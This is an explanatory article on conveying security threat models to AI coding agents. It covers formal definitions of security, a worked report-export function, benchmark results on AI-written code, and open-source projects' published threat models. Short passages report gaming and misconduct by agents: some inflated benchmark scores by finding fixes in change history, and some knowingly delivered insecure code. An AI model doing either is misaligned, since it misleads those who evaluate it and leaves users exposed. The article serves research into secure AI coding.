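# Conveying security threat models and assumptions about attackers to AI systems that write code

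## What is a threat model, and how much of it do developers write down?

A threat model is a statement of what a software system protects, against which attackers, under which assumptions, and what it does not defend against. Security engineers write threat models while they design a system, because the checks the code needs depend on the threat model. A program that only its owner runs can skip most of the checks that a public website needs. AI systems that write code need the same information. A coding assistant proposes code when a developer asks for it. A coding agent reads a project's repository (the stored collection of its code, documents and change history), edits files and runs commands until it has completed the task. Neither has access to assumptions that the developer has not written down.

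Authors use the term "threat model" more or less broadly. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), which advises people who write internet standards, defines it as the capabilities that designers assume an attacker has: information, computing power and control of the system. According to the guidelines, a threat model identifies the threats that concern the designers and explicitly rules others out of scope, since an attacker with enough determination and resources can break nearly any system. In the guidelines' internet example, protocol designers assume that the two communicating computers have not been compromised and that the attacker controls almost everything between them. Such an attacker can read, delete or alter any packet, or forge one that appears to come from a trusted machine. A protocol built on this model does not guarantee security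 once an attacker has taken over one of the two computers.

Rescorla and Korver describe the part of a threat model that covers assumptions about adversaries, namely who the attackers are, what they know and what they control. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, uses the term more broadly for a document that also covers the system, its scope, the people it affects and the responses to each threat. Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025), in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, call such a document the primary engineering record of a design's security analysis. They point out that it may go by another name, such as the rules of a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws and so has to list the attacks that count. It can also show which attackers the designers did not try to defend against, such as someone with physical access to the machine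 or a malicious administrator.

An asset is anything of value to someone with a stake in the system, such as customer data, a password, or the availability of a service. A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one, so the receiving side must check them. W3C advises designers to draw the flow of data first and then add the boundaries, because threats often appear where something crosses one. If a drawing has no boundaries, the designers should ask whether everything in it really has the same privileges. A safeguard is code that enforces a security rule, such as a permission check or an input validator.

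In code security analysis, a source is a point where untrusted data enters a program, and a sink is a sensitive operation that the data can reach, such as a database query. Many vulnerabilities are paths from a source to a sink with no safeguard along the way. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of weakness, such as SQL injection (CWE-89), in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, also public, records individual known vulnerabilities in particular products.

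*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) proposes four questions: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what will we do about it, and did we do a good job? STRIDE is a memory aid for the second question. Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework* lists its six categories, shown here with the property Microsoft says each one violates: spoofing, or pretending to be someone else (authentication); tampering (integrity); repudiation, or denying one's own action (non-repudiation); information disclosure (confidentiality); denial of service (availability); and elevation of privilege, or gaining permissions one should not have (authorization). An analyst goes through a diagram of the system element by element and asks which of the six could happen there. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog, 88% of respondents to a community survey on threat modeling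 named STRIDE as part of their company's strategy. The categories don't specify who the attacker is, so two teams can write "information disclosure" beside the same database when one has in mind a laptop thief and the other a paying customer.

### Secure against whom?

Schneider (2011), in *Blueprint for a Science of Cybersecurity*, calls a system secure when it satisfies a prescribed policy despite attacks. The policy covers both what the system must do (deliver a service, say) and what it must not do (leak secrets). On this account the word "secure" is incomplete until someone supplies the policy and the attacks. Let π be the policy, A a class of attackers, and E a class of environments, meaning the machines, configurations and neighbouring software among which a program p may run. Let Runs(p, a, e) be the set of all runs that p can produce when attacker a acts on it in environment e. Then

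$$p \text{ is secure for } (\pi, A, E) \iff \forall a \in A,\ \forall e \in E,\ \forall t \in \mathrm{Runs}(p,a,e):\ t \text{ satisfies } \pi$$

Researchers on secure compilers use a similar definition. Kruse, Backes and Patrignani (2023), in *Secure Composition of Robust and Optimising Compilers*, say that a component robustly satisfies a property if the whole program has that property no matter what attacker code the component is linked to. Their class A contains every program that the language can express. Practical threat models usually use a smaller class.

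Write Sec(π, A, E) for the set of programs that are secure in this sense. If A is contained in a larger class A′, then

$$\mathrm{Sec}(\pi, A', E) \subseteq \mathrm{Sec}(\pi, A, E)$$

because a program that withstands everyone in A′ withstands, in particular, everyone in A. Enlarging the class of attackers can only shrink the set of secure programs, and the same holds for the class of environments. So a program can stop being secure without a change to a single line of it, if its owner puts it where new people can reach it. Kohnfelder and Shostack make the same point about ordinary components, which face very different inputs on a private network and on the public internet.

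Some policies need a small change to the formula because they can't be checked one run at a time. Take the rule that a customer must not learn whether a rival has an account. A violation is a difference between two runs, one in which the rival has an account and one in which it has none, so no single run can break the rule. Schneider discusses information flow as a policy of this kind. For such policies, we check whether the whole set Runs(p, a, e) belongs to a collection H of acceptable sets. In *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018), a study of secure compilation, the set being checked contains only the runs that the program produces with one particular attacker. The formula therefore still begins with "for every attacker in A", and a larger A can still only shrink the set of secure programs.

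The draft guide that W3C published six days before the June 2026 version cited above leans toward making A as large as possible. It warns against characterising attackers too closely, because no list covers them all and an assumption about their limits can leave a system open to attacks that nobody foresaw. Schneider gives the example of chilling a computer's memory board, which makes it easier to capture the cryptographic keys stored there. Temperature is therefore an input, though designers generally overlook it. But he also remarks that a system that does nothing meets any confidentiality policy. Checks that keep attackers out can keep legitimate users out too, and the formula accounts for that trade-off only if somebody has included the legitimate uses in π.

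### One function in three settings

Consider a short function that fills a report template with a customer's orders.

```python
def export_report(template, customer_id):
    layout = open("templates/" + template).read()
    orders = db.query("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '"
                      + customer_id + "'")
    return fill(layout, orders)
```

It has two sinks, the file read and the database query. Someone who controls `template` can set it to `../config/database.ini` and read a configuration file outside the templates folder (CWE-22, path traversal). Someone who controls `customer_id` can include a quotation mark and rewrite the query to return everybody's orders (CWE-89). Whether either of these is a vulnerability depends on who controls the value.

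In setting (a), the function is part of a command-line tool that its owner runs on their own machine. The owner can already open all those files and query the database directly, so they gain nothing by passing a malicious argument. The function is secure as it stands, assuming nobody else supplies its arguments. That assumption fails if the owner later schedules the tool to process template names that arrive by email.

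In setting (b), the function runs inside an internal service for a company's staff, under an account that can read files an ordinary employee cannot, including the database password. Path traversal would now let a caller read those files, so the function needs to confine file names to the templates folder. The service must also check that the caller is an employee. Whether every employee may export every customer's orders depends on company policy. A small firm's support desk may need all of them, while a bank may restrict each customer's file to one account manager.

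In setting (c), the function serves the public, and the customers who share the service are business rivals. The caller chooses `customer_id` and has a commercial reason to enter a rival's. The function must compare that value with the identity established by the login system. Without this check, it has the weakness catalogued as CWE-639, authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. Neither of the function's two arguments contains the caller's established identity, so whoever writes the check has to know where in the project to find it.

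| Check | (a) Owner's command-line tool | (b) Internal staff service | (c) Public service for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller has logged in | No, the operating system has identified the owner | Yes, as an employee | Yes, as a member of a customer's account |
| Caller may see this `customer_id` | No | Depends on company policy | Yes, on every call |
| File name stays inside the templates folder | No | Yes | Yes |
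| `customer_id` reaches the database as data, never as part of the command | Only so that names with apostrophes work | Yes | Yes |
| Same reply for "no such customer" and "not your customer" | No | Rarely, if staff know the customer list | Yes |
| Limit on the number of exports | No | For reliability | Yes, against denial of service |
| Log of who exported what | No | Yes, if dishonest staff are in scope | Yes |

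Using the version for (c) everywhere would not solve the problem. Its ownership check would block support staff who export reports on a customer's behalf, and its rule about the templates folder would stop the owner of the command-line tool from using a template saved on the desktop.

Suppose a developer asks for "a function that exports a report". The request describes the output that a well-behaved caller should get, and the code above produces it. The obvious test calls the function with a valid template and an existing customer and compares the result with the expected file. The code passes this test in all three settings because the test doesn't include an attack. In settings (b) and (c), the code is correct but exploitable, meaning that it passes its functional tests but an attacker can still abuse it. The request doesn't specify which column of the table applies. The developer has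 left out A, E and the part of π that covers what must not happen, probably without noticing, since anyone on the team knows what kind of service it is.

### What open-source developers keep in their heads

In *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical, and also very hard*, Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) studied how much of this knowledge open-source developers work out deliberately and how much they record. They interviewed 25 developers for an average of about an hour each. The developers averaged 12.9 years of open-source experience, and many worked on projects where security matters, such as cryptographic libraries and password managers.

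Almost all of them (22 to 24 of the 25; the study gives ranges) dealt with threats ad hoc. They thought about threats when a feature seemed to call for it, in many cases by running through a mental checklist of common ones. One developer described a "constant background thought" that somebody could attack the code they were working on. Another did not actively look for threats and put it down to "mostly common sense". Some started from defences, and a few of these applied good practices without determining which threat required them. Only a few participants had built a structured method into their work, such as STRIDE or attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the steps that lead to it. The 88% for STRIDE is much higher, but that survey asked about company strategy, and its respondents were interested enough in threat modeling to answer a survey on it.

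The reasons they gave were mostly practical. Open-source contributors are mostly volunteers, and several participants thought that structured threat modeling would take time they did not have or drive other volunteers away. Teams are scattered and members come and go, which makes it hard to get everyone together. Projects without a company behind them had no security specialists, and a few participants believed that without specialists, a structured method was no better than an informal one. Some projects began as hobbies, and their developers did not think about security until other people started using them.

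One developer said that written threat models are "prone to rotting" as the code changes. Another found it discouraging to maintain a large body of text that no tool enforces, in the hope that other maintainers would read it. Kaur and colleagues think the participants overestimate the work involved, since developers can apply STRIDE to a few components and skip most of the paperwork. About half of the participants were satisfied that their informal practice was enough.

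Most participants drew diagrams of their systems, and the rest relied on mental models alone. About half communicated threats mainly through issue trackers, which are lists of a project's bugs and tasks. Each issue usually covers one threat, so a reader cannot easily reconstruct the whole threat model from them. Some participants kept what they had private. One had documentation "only on my hard drive", and the developer who used attack trees shared neither the process nor the list of attacks. On one large company-backed project, a security team had turned a full threat model into a checklist for everyone who reviews code. This was about the most usable record in the study, but the participant preferred to keep the details confidential. A developer who had made security contributions to several projects could hardly recall one that explained its internal security decisions, which might appear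 in a code comment but were "otherwise just invisible".

Threat modeling is probably less common in open source as a whole than in this sample. Kaur and colleagues sought out security-related projects and excluded developers who never think about threats, yet more than half of the participants had at least one project for which they had done no threat modeling. The researchers also counted known vulnerabilities in 32 of the participants' projects and found no clear relationship between the number of vulnerabilities and how structured the threat modeling was. The three projects with more structured processes had 0, 95 and 2, while most of the informal ones had none or one and some had more than 30. The projects were too few, and too different in size and purpose, to support a firm conclusion, but an experienced maintainer with a good mental checklist may well do fine without a structured process.

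The researchers warn that contributors who do not know about a project's private design decisions may make wrong security assumptions in the code they add. They had human newcomers in mind, but a coding agent also begins most of its tasks without knowing about these decisions.

### What reaches a coding agent

A language model produces code from the text in its input and from patterns it learned in training. In a coding agent, the software around the model assembles that input. It starts with standing instructions from the company that makes the agent, then adds the repository's agent instruction file, if there is one, and the developer's request. An agent instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains developers' guidance for every task in the project. As the agent works, it searches the repository for names and phrases related to the task, opens files that match, and adds what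 it finds to the input, together with the output of the commands and tests it runs. A large repository is many times longer than the maximum input, so the agent works from a selection of the repository's contents.

An assumption can be lost at each of these steps. Suppose the maintainers of the public service in setting (c) ask an agent to write `export_report`. They do not mention in the request that customers are rivals, and the maker cannot include this in the standing instructions, because those are the same for every project.

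An instruction file could state the threat model, but most projects have no such file. Hora, Montandon and Costa (2026), in *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?*, examined 10,000 active GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity). They found a CLAUDE.md in 9.0% and an AGENTS.md in 8.5%. Some repositories may have both, so between 9% and 17.5% have at least one. These counts don't show whether any of the files mentions an attacker.

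A threat model could go in SECURITY.md, which Hora and colleagues found in 13.5% of repositories, but the file usually serves another purpose. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (2025) describes it as setting out how outsiders should report a vulnerability. Among the 711 issues about SECURITY.md in that study, 79.5% of the requests were to add the file.

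The remaining source is the code, where a search for "export" might turn up an older function that was written when the service was internal and has no ownership check. Such a function is an insecure exemplar, meaning existing code that handles the same kind of untrusted input without the needed safeguard and that the model may imitate. The check that protects the other pages might run in a gateway configured in a different repository. Kohnfelder and Shostack doubt that anyone can derive a complete threat model from source code, even with all of it in view, because developers leave some choices unrecorded and the code doesn't include operating procedures and policies. The missing sentence may be in a three-year-old issue, where somebody wrote that two customers were competitors and must not see each other's orders. But the issue tracker is separate from the repository's files, so the agent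 will read that issue only if it has access and something in the task prompts it to look.

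## What happens when a coding assistant has to guess who the attacker is?

An agent that never finds the issue about rival customers still has to write `export_report` and choose its checks. It may leave out the ownership check because nobody told it that customers must not see each other's orders. This is a specification failure, meaning insecure code that a model writes because it lacked the information that a security property was required. Alternatively, the developer may have explained the rule, but the model compared the wrong two values when trying to enforce it. This is a capability failure, meaning insecure code that a model writes because it could not implement a required property even though it had that information.

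*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) uses this distinction to reinterpret low scores on secure-coding benchmarks. Testers typically give a model a description of what a program should do, without security requirements, then run security tests the model has not seen. Farinha argues that scores are low partly because the model has to guess which security properties apply, although people often read low scores as evidence that the model writes insecure code. Better information about attackers can fix a specification failure, but it won't help a model that can't write the required check.

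The score alone cannot separate the two. Let g be the probability that a model treats a security property as required, whether by reasoning or by habit, and c the probability that it implements the property correctly when it does. Then, roughly,

$$P(\text{secure}) \approx g \times c$$

and the benchmark measures only the product. A model with g = 0.5 and c = 1 thinks of the check half the time and always gets it right. A model with g = 1 and c = 0.5 always tries and fails half the time. Both score 50%, but stating the requirement would take one of them to 100% and do nothing for the other.

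### One model, three prompts

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) allows a rough attempt at separating g from c because it tests the same model with different amounts of security information. Each task is to build a web backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and answers users' requests. The 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios, such as a login service, with 14 programming frameworks. The model starts from an API specification, a formal list of the requests the backend must accept, the fields in each request and the expected replies, and has no existing code to read or imitate.

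The benchmark software starts the finished application in an isolated container and runs functional tests. It then sends malicious requests that security experts wrote for that scenario. To be scored as both correct and secure, a program has to pass every functional test and withstand every attack. A successful exploit proves that the program is insecure, but the failure of every exploit is weaker evidence that it is secure, because each scenario has only one to four security tests and the whole benchmark covers 13 types of weakness.

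In the original experiments, the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, exploits worked against about half of the correct programs each model wrote.

The benchmark uses three prompts. The baseline contains the specification and doesn't mention security. The second adds a generic security reminder. The third, the "oracle" prompt, lists the weaknesses that the exploits will test and asks the model to avoid them. No real developer could anticipate these so exactly, and the benchmark's paper calls this prompt unrealistic. Its purpose is to estimate the most that prompting alone could achieve. In the notation above, it is an attempt to push g close to 1.

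Farinha records the leaderboard's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as of 4 October 2026. The last two columns here are derived from the other figures.

| Prompt | Correct | Correct and secure | Correct but exploitable | Secure share of correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 0.862 | 0.561 | 0.301 | 65% |
| Generic reminder | 0.847 | 0.661 | 0.186 | 78% |
| Oracle reminder | 0.809 | 0.686 | 0.123 | 85% |

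The oracle gap is the difference between 0.686 and 0.561, or 12.5 percentage points. The model is the same in every row, so it could already write many of those additional secure programs but did not until prompted to. The effect on security alone is larger than the gap, because the rate of correct but exploitable programs fell by 17.8 points. The rate of correct programs also fell, by 5.3 points, which reduced the net gain to 12.5.

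On these tasks, the generic reminder alone produced ten of the 12.5 points gained, so listing the weaknesses added little. This may be because the scenarios are ordinary web services that strangers can reach, and the exploits target common weaknesses. A model reminded of security can guess that threat model fairly well. It would probably guess less well for an application with its own rules about who may see what.

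Farinha also reran the baseline and oracle prompts on the 28 scenarios in one Python framework. In one scenario, the baseline program failed a test that sends it a regular expression (a text-matching pattern) designed to take a very long time to evaluate. With the oracle prompt, which mentions this weakness, the model wrote a program that passed, which makes the baseline result a clear example of a specification failure.

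Most of the gap is harder to interpret. A reminder can raise c as well as g, because naming a weakness may prompt the model to recall the standard defence. It also doesn't always raise g to 1. A model warned about authorization bypass still has to work out which user owns which record, and if it guesses wrong, the cause is again missing information.

The tests cause some of the failures. A few functional tests use values that the specification never mentions, such as the password `pass1`. In Farinha's own experiment, which supplied security requirements in another way, some programs failed because they required longer passwords. Similar strictness may explain part of the functional loss under the oracle prompt. The size of the gap is also uncertain. It was 21.4 points in Farinha's rerun, but with only 28 tasks, the rerun's results are statistically compatible with the published rates for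 correct and secure programs.

Some insecure code isn't explained by a lack of knowledge or skill. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) studies "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and accept what an AI writes with little inspection. In 90 of the 434 runs it examined on this point, the agent recognised the risk and still delivered insecure code, so it had the information and may well have had the ability. The study also tested each combination of vulnerability and set-up three times, and 22% of the combinations gave both secure and insecure results. One failure on a task is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge or skill.

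### Agents working on real projects

Most professional programming adds to code that already exists. For *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), Zhao, Wang and colleagues built SusVibes, a set of 186 feature requests from open-source projects. Human programmers had originally implemented each feature with a vulnerability. The agent SWE-Agent, using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working solutions for 57% of the requests and secure ones for 11.8%.

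The security company Endor Labs maintains an extended version with 200 tasks. According to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*, some newer agents inflated their scores by finding the fixes in a project's change history, so the company added checks for cheating. The top entry for security in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, from April 2026, is the code editor Cursor running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with 84.9% of solutions functional and 24.0% secure. Endor Labs concludes that agents are getting better at writing working code but not safe code. That seems too harsh, since the secure rate is about twice the 2025 figure, though the two sets of tasks are not identical.

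*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge et al., 2026) tested newer models on a broader set of tasks. The researchers started from 150 real vulnerabilities, 115 from the CVE list and 35 from Java code at security experts' own companies. For each vulnerability, they removed the affected code at three scales (single functions, whole files, or a large part of the source tree) and had agents write it again, which gave 450 tasks in seven languages. The specifications describe only what the code should do, and reviewers removed wording that hinted at the fix or required the vulnerable design. Hidden security tests replay an attack against the running program. The researchers accepted a test only if the original vulnerable code failed it and the repaired code passed.

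Six agents attempted each task once, without internet access. Five passed the functional tests on about 90% of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed them on 73.6%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both functional and secure, at 25.1%. GPT-5.6-Sol reached 24.7%, and the lowest rate was 16.4%. The figures exclude the models that Anthropic and OpenAI released later in the year. They are also not estimates of how often everyday AI-written code is vulnerable, because every task comes from a place where human developers had made a mistake, and the researchers favoured harder cases.

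The results by type of weakness say more about guessing than the totals do. The percentages below pool all six agents.

| Weakness | Scenarios | What the code has to get right | Functional and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 24 | Stay within the memory that belongs to it | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | 24 | Keep file names inside the intended folder | 24.3% |
| Injection | 40 | Treat input as data, never as a command | 23.9% |
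| Deserialization | 7 | Build only the expected kinds of object from incoming data | 19.0% |
| Access control | 24 | Decide who may act | 18.3% |
| Input validation | 16 | Decide which inputs to reject | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | 7 | Decide which addresses the server may contact for a user | 2.4% |
| Information exposure | 8 | Decide which data to withhold | 0.7% |

A careful programmer can check the bounds of an array without knowing anything about the attacker, but deciding which data to withhold requires knowing who is asking and what the owner considers secret, and the specifications did not include that. Six agents attempted eight information-exposure scenarios at three scales, and one of the 144 attempts succeeded. Wu and colleagues conclude that agents secure code as a side effect of writing it well, without anticipating how people will use and attack it after deployment.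 The bottom two rows are based on few scenarios, but every agent did badly on them.

One of the Java tasks shows how competent work can still contain a specification failure. The agent had to rebuild a service that imports archives of data, and the specification required each entry to be parsed as YAML, a text format for structured data. Kimi-K3 wrote a 207-line class and 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a bug with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because it used the YAML library's default loader, which creates whatever kind of object the file specifies, including kinds that an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's restricted loader and passed. The default loader would matter much less if only the server's owner could upload archives.

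Wu and colleagues' security experts also read 120 failed attempts and found that both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. Some of Claude Fable 5's other attempts failed because Anthropic's content-safety filter rejected them. A low score can therefore reflect refusals and memorised bugs as well as bad guesses about attackers.

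The researchers then reran four of the agents with one added sentence asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 gained 15.6 and 16.9 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 1.1. Most tasks remained insecure, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the models still lack secure-coding knowledge. That explanation is plausible for memory safety, where the three agents that improved still failed about half of the tasks, but less convincing for information exposure and server-side request forgery, which stayed among the lowest-scoring categories. A general request for security does not specify which data to keep from whom, and many of the failures in those two categories may therefore still be specification failures.

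Agents also differ in how hard they look for requirements that nobody has stated. In *SecureVibe*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the much less secure Qwen 3.5 35B on SusVibes tasks for which both had written working code. Qwen was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden risks. On tasks where GPT-5.6 Sol had a bigger lead in planning for the relevant risk, it also tended to have a bigger lead in security (a correlation of 0.50). The correlation was higher for writing the relevant safeguard (0.65), as expected, because passing the test mostly depends on writing the right safeguard.

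### What developers leave out of the request

Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The result is still widely repeated, including in the introduction to *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies. But the 2023 study tested much older assistants, so it is better evidence of people's overconfidence than of the security of code that current models write.

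In a later experiment, Serafini and colleagues gave developers manipulated ChatGPT answers. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) report in *From Preventive to Reactive* that the developers often trusted insecure suggestions, such as the outdated MD5 hash function, but that security prompts and warnings reduced their use of insecure code.

Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers between November 2025 and January 2026. They grouped the developers by when they entered the profession: six before AI assistants became widely available, four while the tools were spreading, and five from 2024 onward. After the interview, 14 of them did a programming task with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro while the researchers watched. Participants could add a feature, start a new project or debug existing code, and the task descriptions did not mention security.

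Many of the developers now think about security when reviewing code rather than while writing it. One said "I become lazy with AI tools" and admitted to no longer reading line by line. Most rated their trust in the assistant between 4 and 7 out of 10, and several said they check its output carefully. But in the programming sessions, few if any mentioned security in their opening requests, even though they had discussed it in an interview only minutes earlier. The study reports in most places that none of the 14 mentioned it, and in one place that 12 did not.

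One participant said that assistants focus on functionality and readability and don't consider security by default. Another checks the code for passwords stored as plain text and secret keys written directly into it. The feature task produced an example very similar to `export_report`. Participants had to build a page where users update their profiles, and each request contained a user ID. In one session, the assistant used that ID to identify the caller, so anyone could edit another user's profile by changing the number. The developer noticed immediately that "there is no check for that". A second developer found more problems by asking the assistant, once it had finished, whether any security concerns remained. The other 12 either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

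The two developers who caught something came from different cohorts, and Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience with AI did not reliably predict performance. With only two successes to compare and no participant with more than five years of experience, the study could hardly have found otherwise. Two members of the "pre-AI" group had only two years of experience, less than some of the developers who supposedly started after them. How developers with decades of practice brief an assistant is still unknown.

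## What should a threat model written for an AI reader say?

Developers rarely mention attackers when they ask for code, but a project can keep its threat model in a file that a coding agent reads before it starts. The maintainers of several large open-source projects have written such a file, mainly to tell people and tools that report bugs which bugs count as vulnerabilities. A coding agent has to decide which checks to include before the code exists, but both decisions depend on who controls which parts of the system.

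### What the Linux kernel guarantees and assumes

The kernel is the core of an operating system, controlling the hardware and keeping users' programs apart. The Linux kernel project added a threat model on 12 May, according to the kernel's change log (2026). Tarreau (2026) explains in *Documentation*, the patch that added it, that automated tools were finding bugs throughout the kernel, and that people who did not know its threat model were reporting ordinary bugs to the private security list.

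The Linux kernel's threat model begins with guarantees. Users without special privileges can keep their files, memory, running programs and network traffic private from one another. They also cannot change the kernel's configuration or crash the machine. Such actions require a capability, a part of the administrator's power that the administrator can grant separately, such as CAP_NET_ADMIN, which lets its holder change network settings.

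The guarantees depend on assumptions about hardware and administrators. The kernel's developers assume that hardware behaves according to its specifications. When a processor leaks data that it should isolate, they usually add mitigations, but they promise only their best effort. Administrators are responsible for keeping the system up to date and for the permissions they grant. If an administrator gives a user access to a debugging interface that exposes sensitive information, that access is not a breach.

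A long list of exclusions follows, including outdated versions, experimental features, and attacks that need physical access to an ordinary machine. One covers crafted file system images, which are disk contents an attacker has arranged to make the driver reading them malfunction. The developers treat the resulting crash as a regular bug because mounting a disk, which makes its files accessible, is a privileged operation, and administrators are responsible for what they mount. The exclusion doesn't apply to a driver whose documentation describes it as hardened against hostile inputs.

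This reasoning holds only if ordinary users can't mount disks themselves. Linux can let them create a "user namespace", an environment in which they hold every capability, but the threat model specifies that they still can't mount disks there. An agent can work out from these statements that a false length field on a disk is a reliability problem, whereas a false length in a request from an ordinary program is a possible attack.

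The kernel's instructions for reporting bugs say that many AI-generated reports invent theoretical consequences, and advise people to have their tool read the documentation when it evaluates a bug. The day after the threat model was added, Corbet (2026) wrote a patch, *docs*, that put the file's exact location in this passage so that readers would not have to search for it. Corbet also corrected an error in the threat model, whose first version reserved many administrative actions for holders of a single capability, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, although other capabilities give similar power. A tool that took that sentence literally could have reported an authorised administrator's normal work as a breach.

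A reader also needs to know whose threat model it is. In *Documentation*, a mailing-list thread about the draft, Obenour (2026) objected that the kernel's model excludes malicious USB devices, although some systems built on Linux defend against them. Obenour named Google's Chrome OS and, less certainly, Qubes OS, and said that tools like Cellebrite's commonly attack the kernel through USB. Tarreau replied that the document records the kernel's current position, which is to trust the hardware it runs on. An agent that relied on the kernel's document while working on Chrome OS could leave out checks that Google wants.

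### Why an exclusion needs a reason

curl is a program and library for transferring data over networks. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* has a section called "Not security issues" with 19 entries, most of which include a reason. One entry excludes transfers that never end. Transfers can stall for harmless reasons, so every application that uses curl already needs a way to cope, such as a timeout. The entry also has a limit: a bug that gets around the usual countermeasures might be a security problem.

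In one bug that the policy doesn't mention, a malicious server makes curl repeat the same request until the application's timeout stops it. In another, the server's reply makes curl ignore the timeout. A bare rule such as "denial of service is out of scope" would exclude both. The policy's reason, that the application can already deal with the problem, excludes the repeated requests but not the disabled timeout.

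Another entry excludes attacks that trick a user into running a crafted curl command. Anyone who can do that could get the user to run something much worse, such as a command that deletes every file. The reasoning is a comparison. Let B be the set of things an attacker can already do from the position needed to trigger the bug, and G the set of things that the bug makes possible. Then

$$\text{the bug gives the attacker something new} \iff G \not\subseteq B$$

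An exclusion stated without its reason covers only one kind of bug. If the threat model also includes the reason, which describes B, a reader can make the same comparison for a bug that nobody anticipated. The kernel's exclusion of actions by the all-powerful root user works the same way. An early draft of the kernel document, which Tarreau posted in April, began with the general principle that a bug is not a security bug if the reporter must first undermine the system under attack.

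Some exclusions are decisions that no reader could derive. curl's maintainers close reports of low or medium severity that affect only releases more than three years old, because they lack the time to handle them, but they could have set the cutoff at two years or five. The web framework Django gives reasons for its fixed limits. Its security team rejects reports that depend on request headers or URLs longer than 8K bytes, since production web servers already block such requests. A tool can easily apply the number, and the reason shows when it might not hold, such as on a server with an unusually high limit.

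People and tools can also interpret reasons differently. curl's maintainers concede that people may disagree about whether a memory leak is small, and a tool may apply a reason to cases it wasn't meant to cover. A project that wants predictable decisions can give the rule, the reason and the known exceptions.

### What happened when scanners read curl's policy

In May 2026, an open-source developer ran a couple of AI-assisted scanners on curl's source code. The scanners had read the policy and applied it, labelling several real bugs as worth fixing but not security issues.

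One scanner found that curl handles the parts of a web form with a recursive function that has no depth limit. It built a 150,000-line configuration file that made curl run out of stack, the memory that holds nested function calls. It filed the crash as a quality bug because an attacker would have to supply the configuration or the command-line arguments.

The policy's entry mentions crafted command lines but not configuration files, so the scanner appears to have applied the same reasoning to them. That is sensible if the file belongs to the person running curl, but it would be wrong for a web service that builds the file from customer input, because those customers can't run commands on the server.

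The developer thought the results contained less noise than comparable scans of projects without a written policy. This is one person's observation, with no control run on the same code without the policy. curl is also unusually well tested, which could affect the mix of bugs a scanner finds. The results would look less noisy even if the scanners had demoted genuine vulnerabilities, and the account doesn't include an estimate of how often they did.

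It also concerns finding bugs rather than writing code. A scanner has a particular bug to compare with each entry, but an agent writing a new function has to notice which entries matter before there is a bug. A list of exclusions mostly shows the agent which checks it can skip, so it also needs requirements that state what the code must do.

A published threat model may go unused. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, already had one when it received more than 30 invalid reports between 15 December 2025 and 15 January 2026. The OpenJS Foundation (2026), which supports the project, attributes a surge in reports largely to AI-powered tools. Most of the reported problems are bugs worth fixing but fall outside the threat model. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, recommend that maintainers document the intended uses of their software,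 the configurations they forbid and the problems that don't concern them. They admit that tools may still report those problems, but maintainers can then point to the document when they decline the reports.

### One project's exclusion is another's requirement

Node.js' *Security* page lists what Node.js does and does not trust. Node.js does not trust network data that it processes before passing it to the application, or the contents of files that the application opens through it. It trusts "everything else", including the operating system, the code it runs, and any input that this code passes to it. If an application passes an attacker's text to a Node.js function without the necessary checks, the application is at fault.

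The phrase "everything else" makes any input that nobody thought to list trusted by default. This default suits Node.js because it exists to run code that its owner has chosen. A public web service should instead treat any input that its threat model doesn't mention as hostile.

In a later revision, Node.js also defined which denial-of-service bugs count as vulnerabilities. Among other conditions, an untrusted party must be able to trigger the bug without a mistake by the application, the attack must do damage far out of proportion to the resources it takes, and ordinary measures such as restarting the process must not be enough to contain it. A tool can check a bug against these conditions more easily than against a word like "serious".

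Django's policy includes code examples of invalid reports. In one, a web page passes an email address from the visitor's request straight to Django's function for sending mail. In another, the page passes the visitor's text into a raw database query. Django's team rejects such reports because the application's developer is responsible for checking user input. The policy also includes a corrected version of the mail example, in which a form validates the address first.

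An agent working on Django itself can therefore assume that the application has checked these values, but an agent building a website with Django has to write the checks. For this reason, a project should restate the exclusions of the libraries it uses as rules for its own code. Django's *Emphasise user responsibility within "Reporting security issues" to detail invalid reports*, the request that led to these examples, adds that the responsibility doesn't change when an AI tool generated the insecure code.

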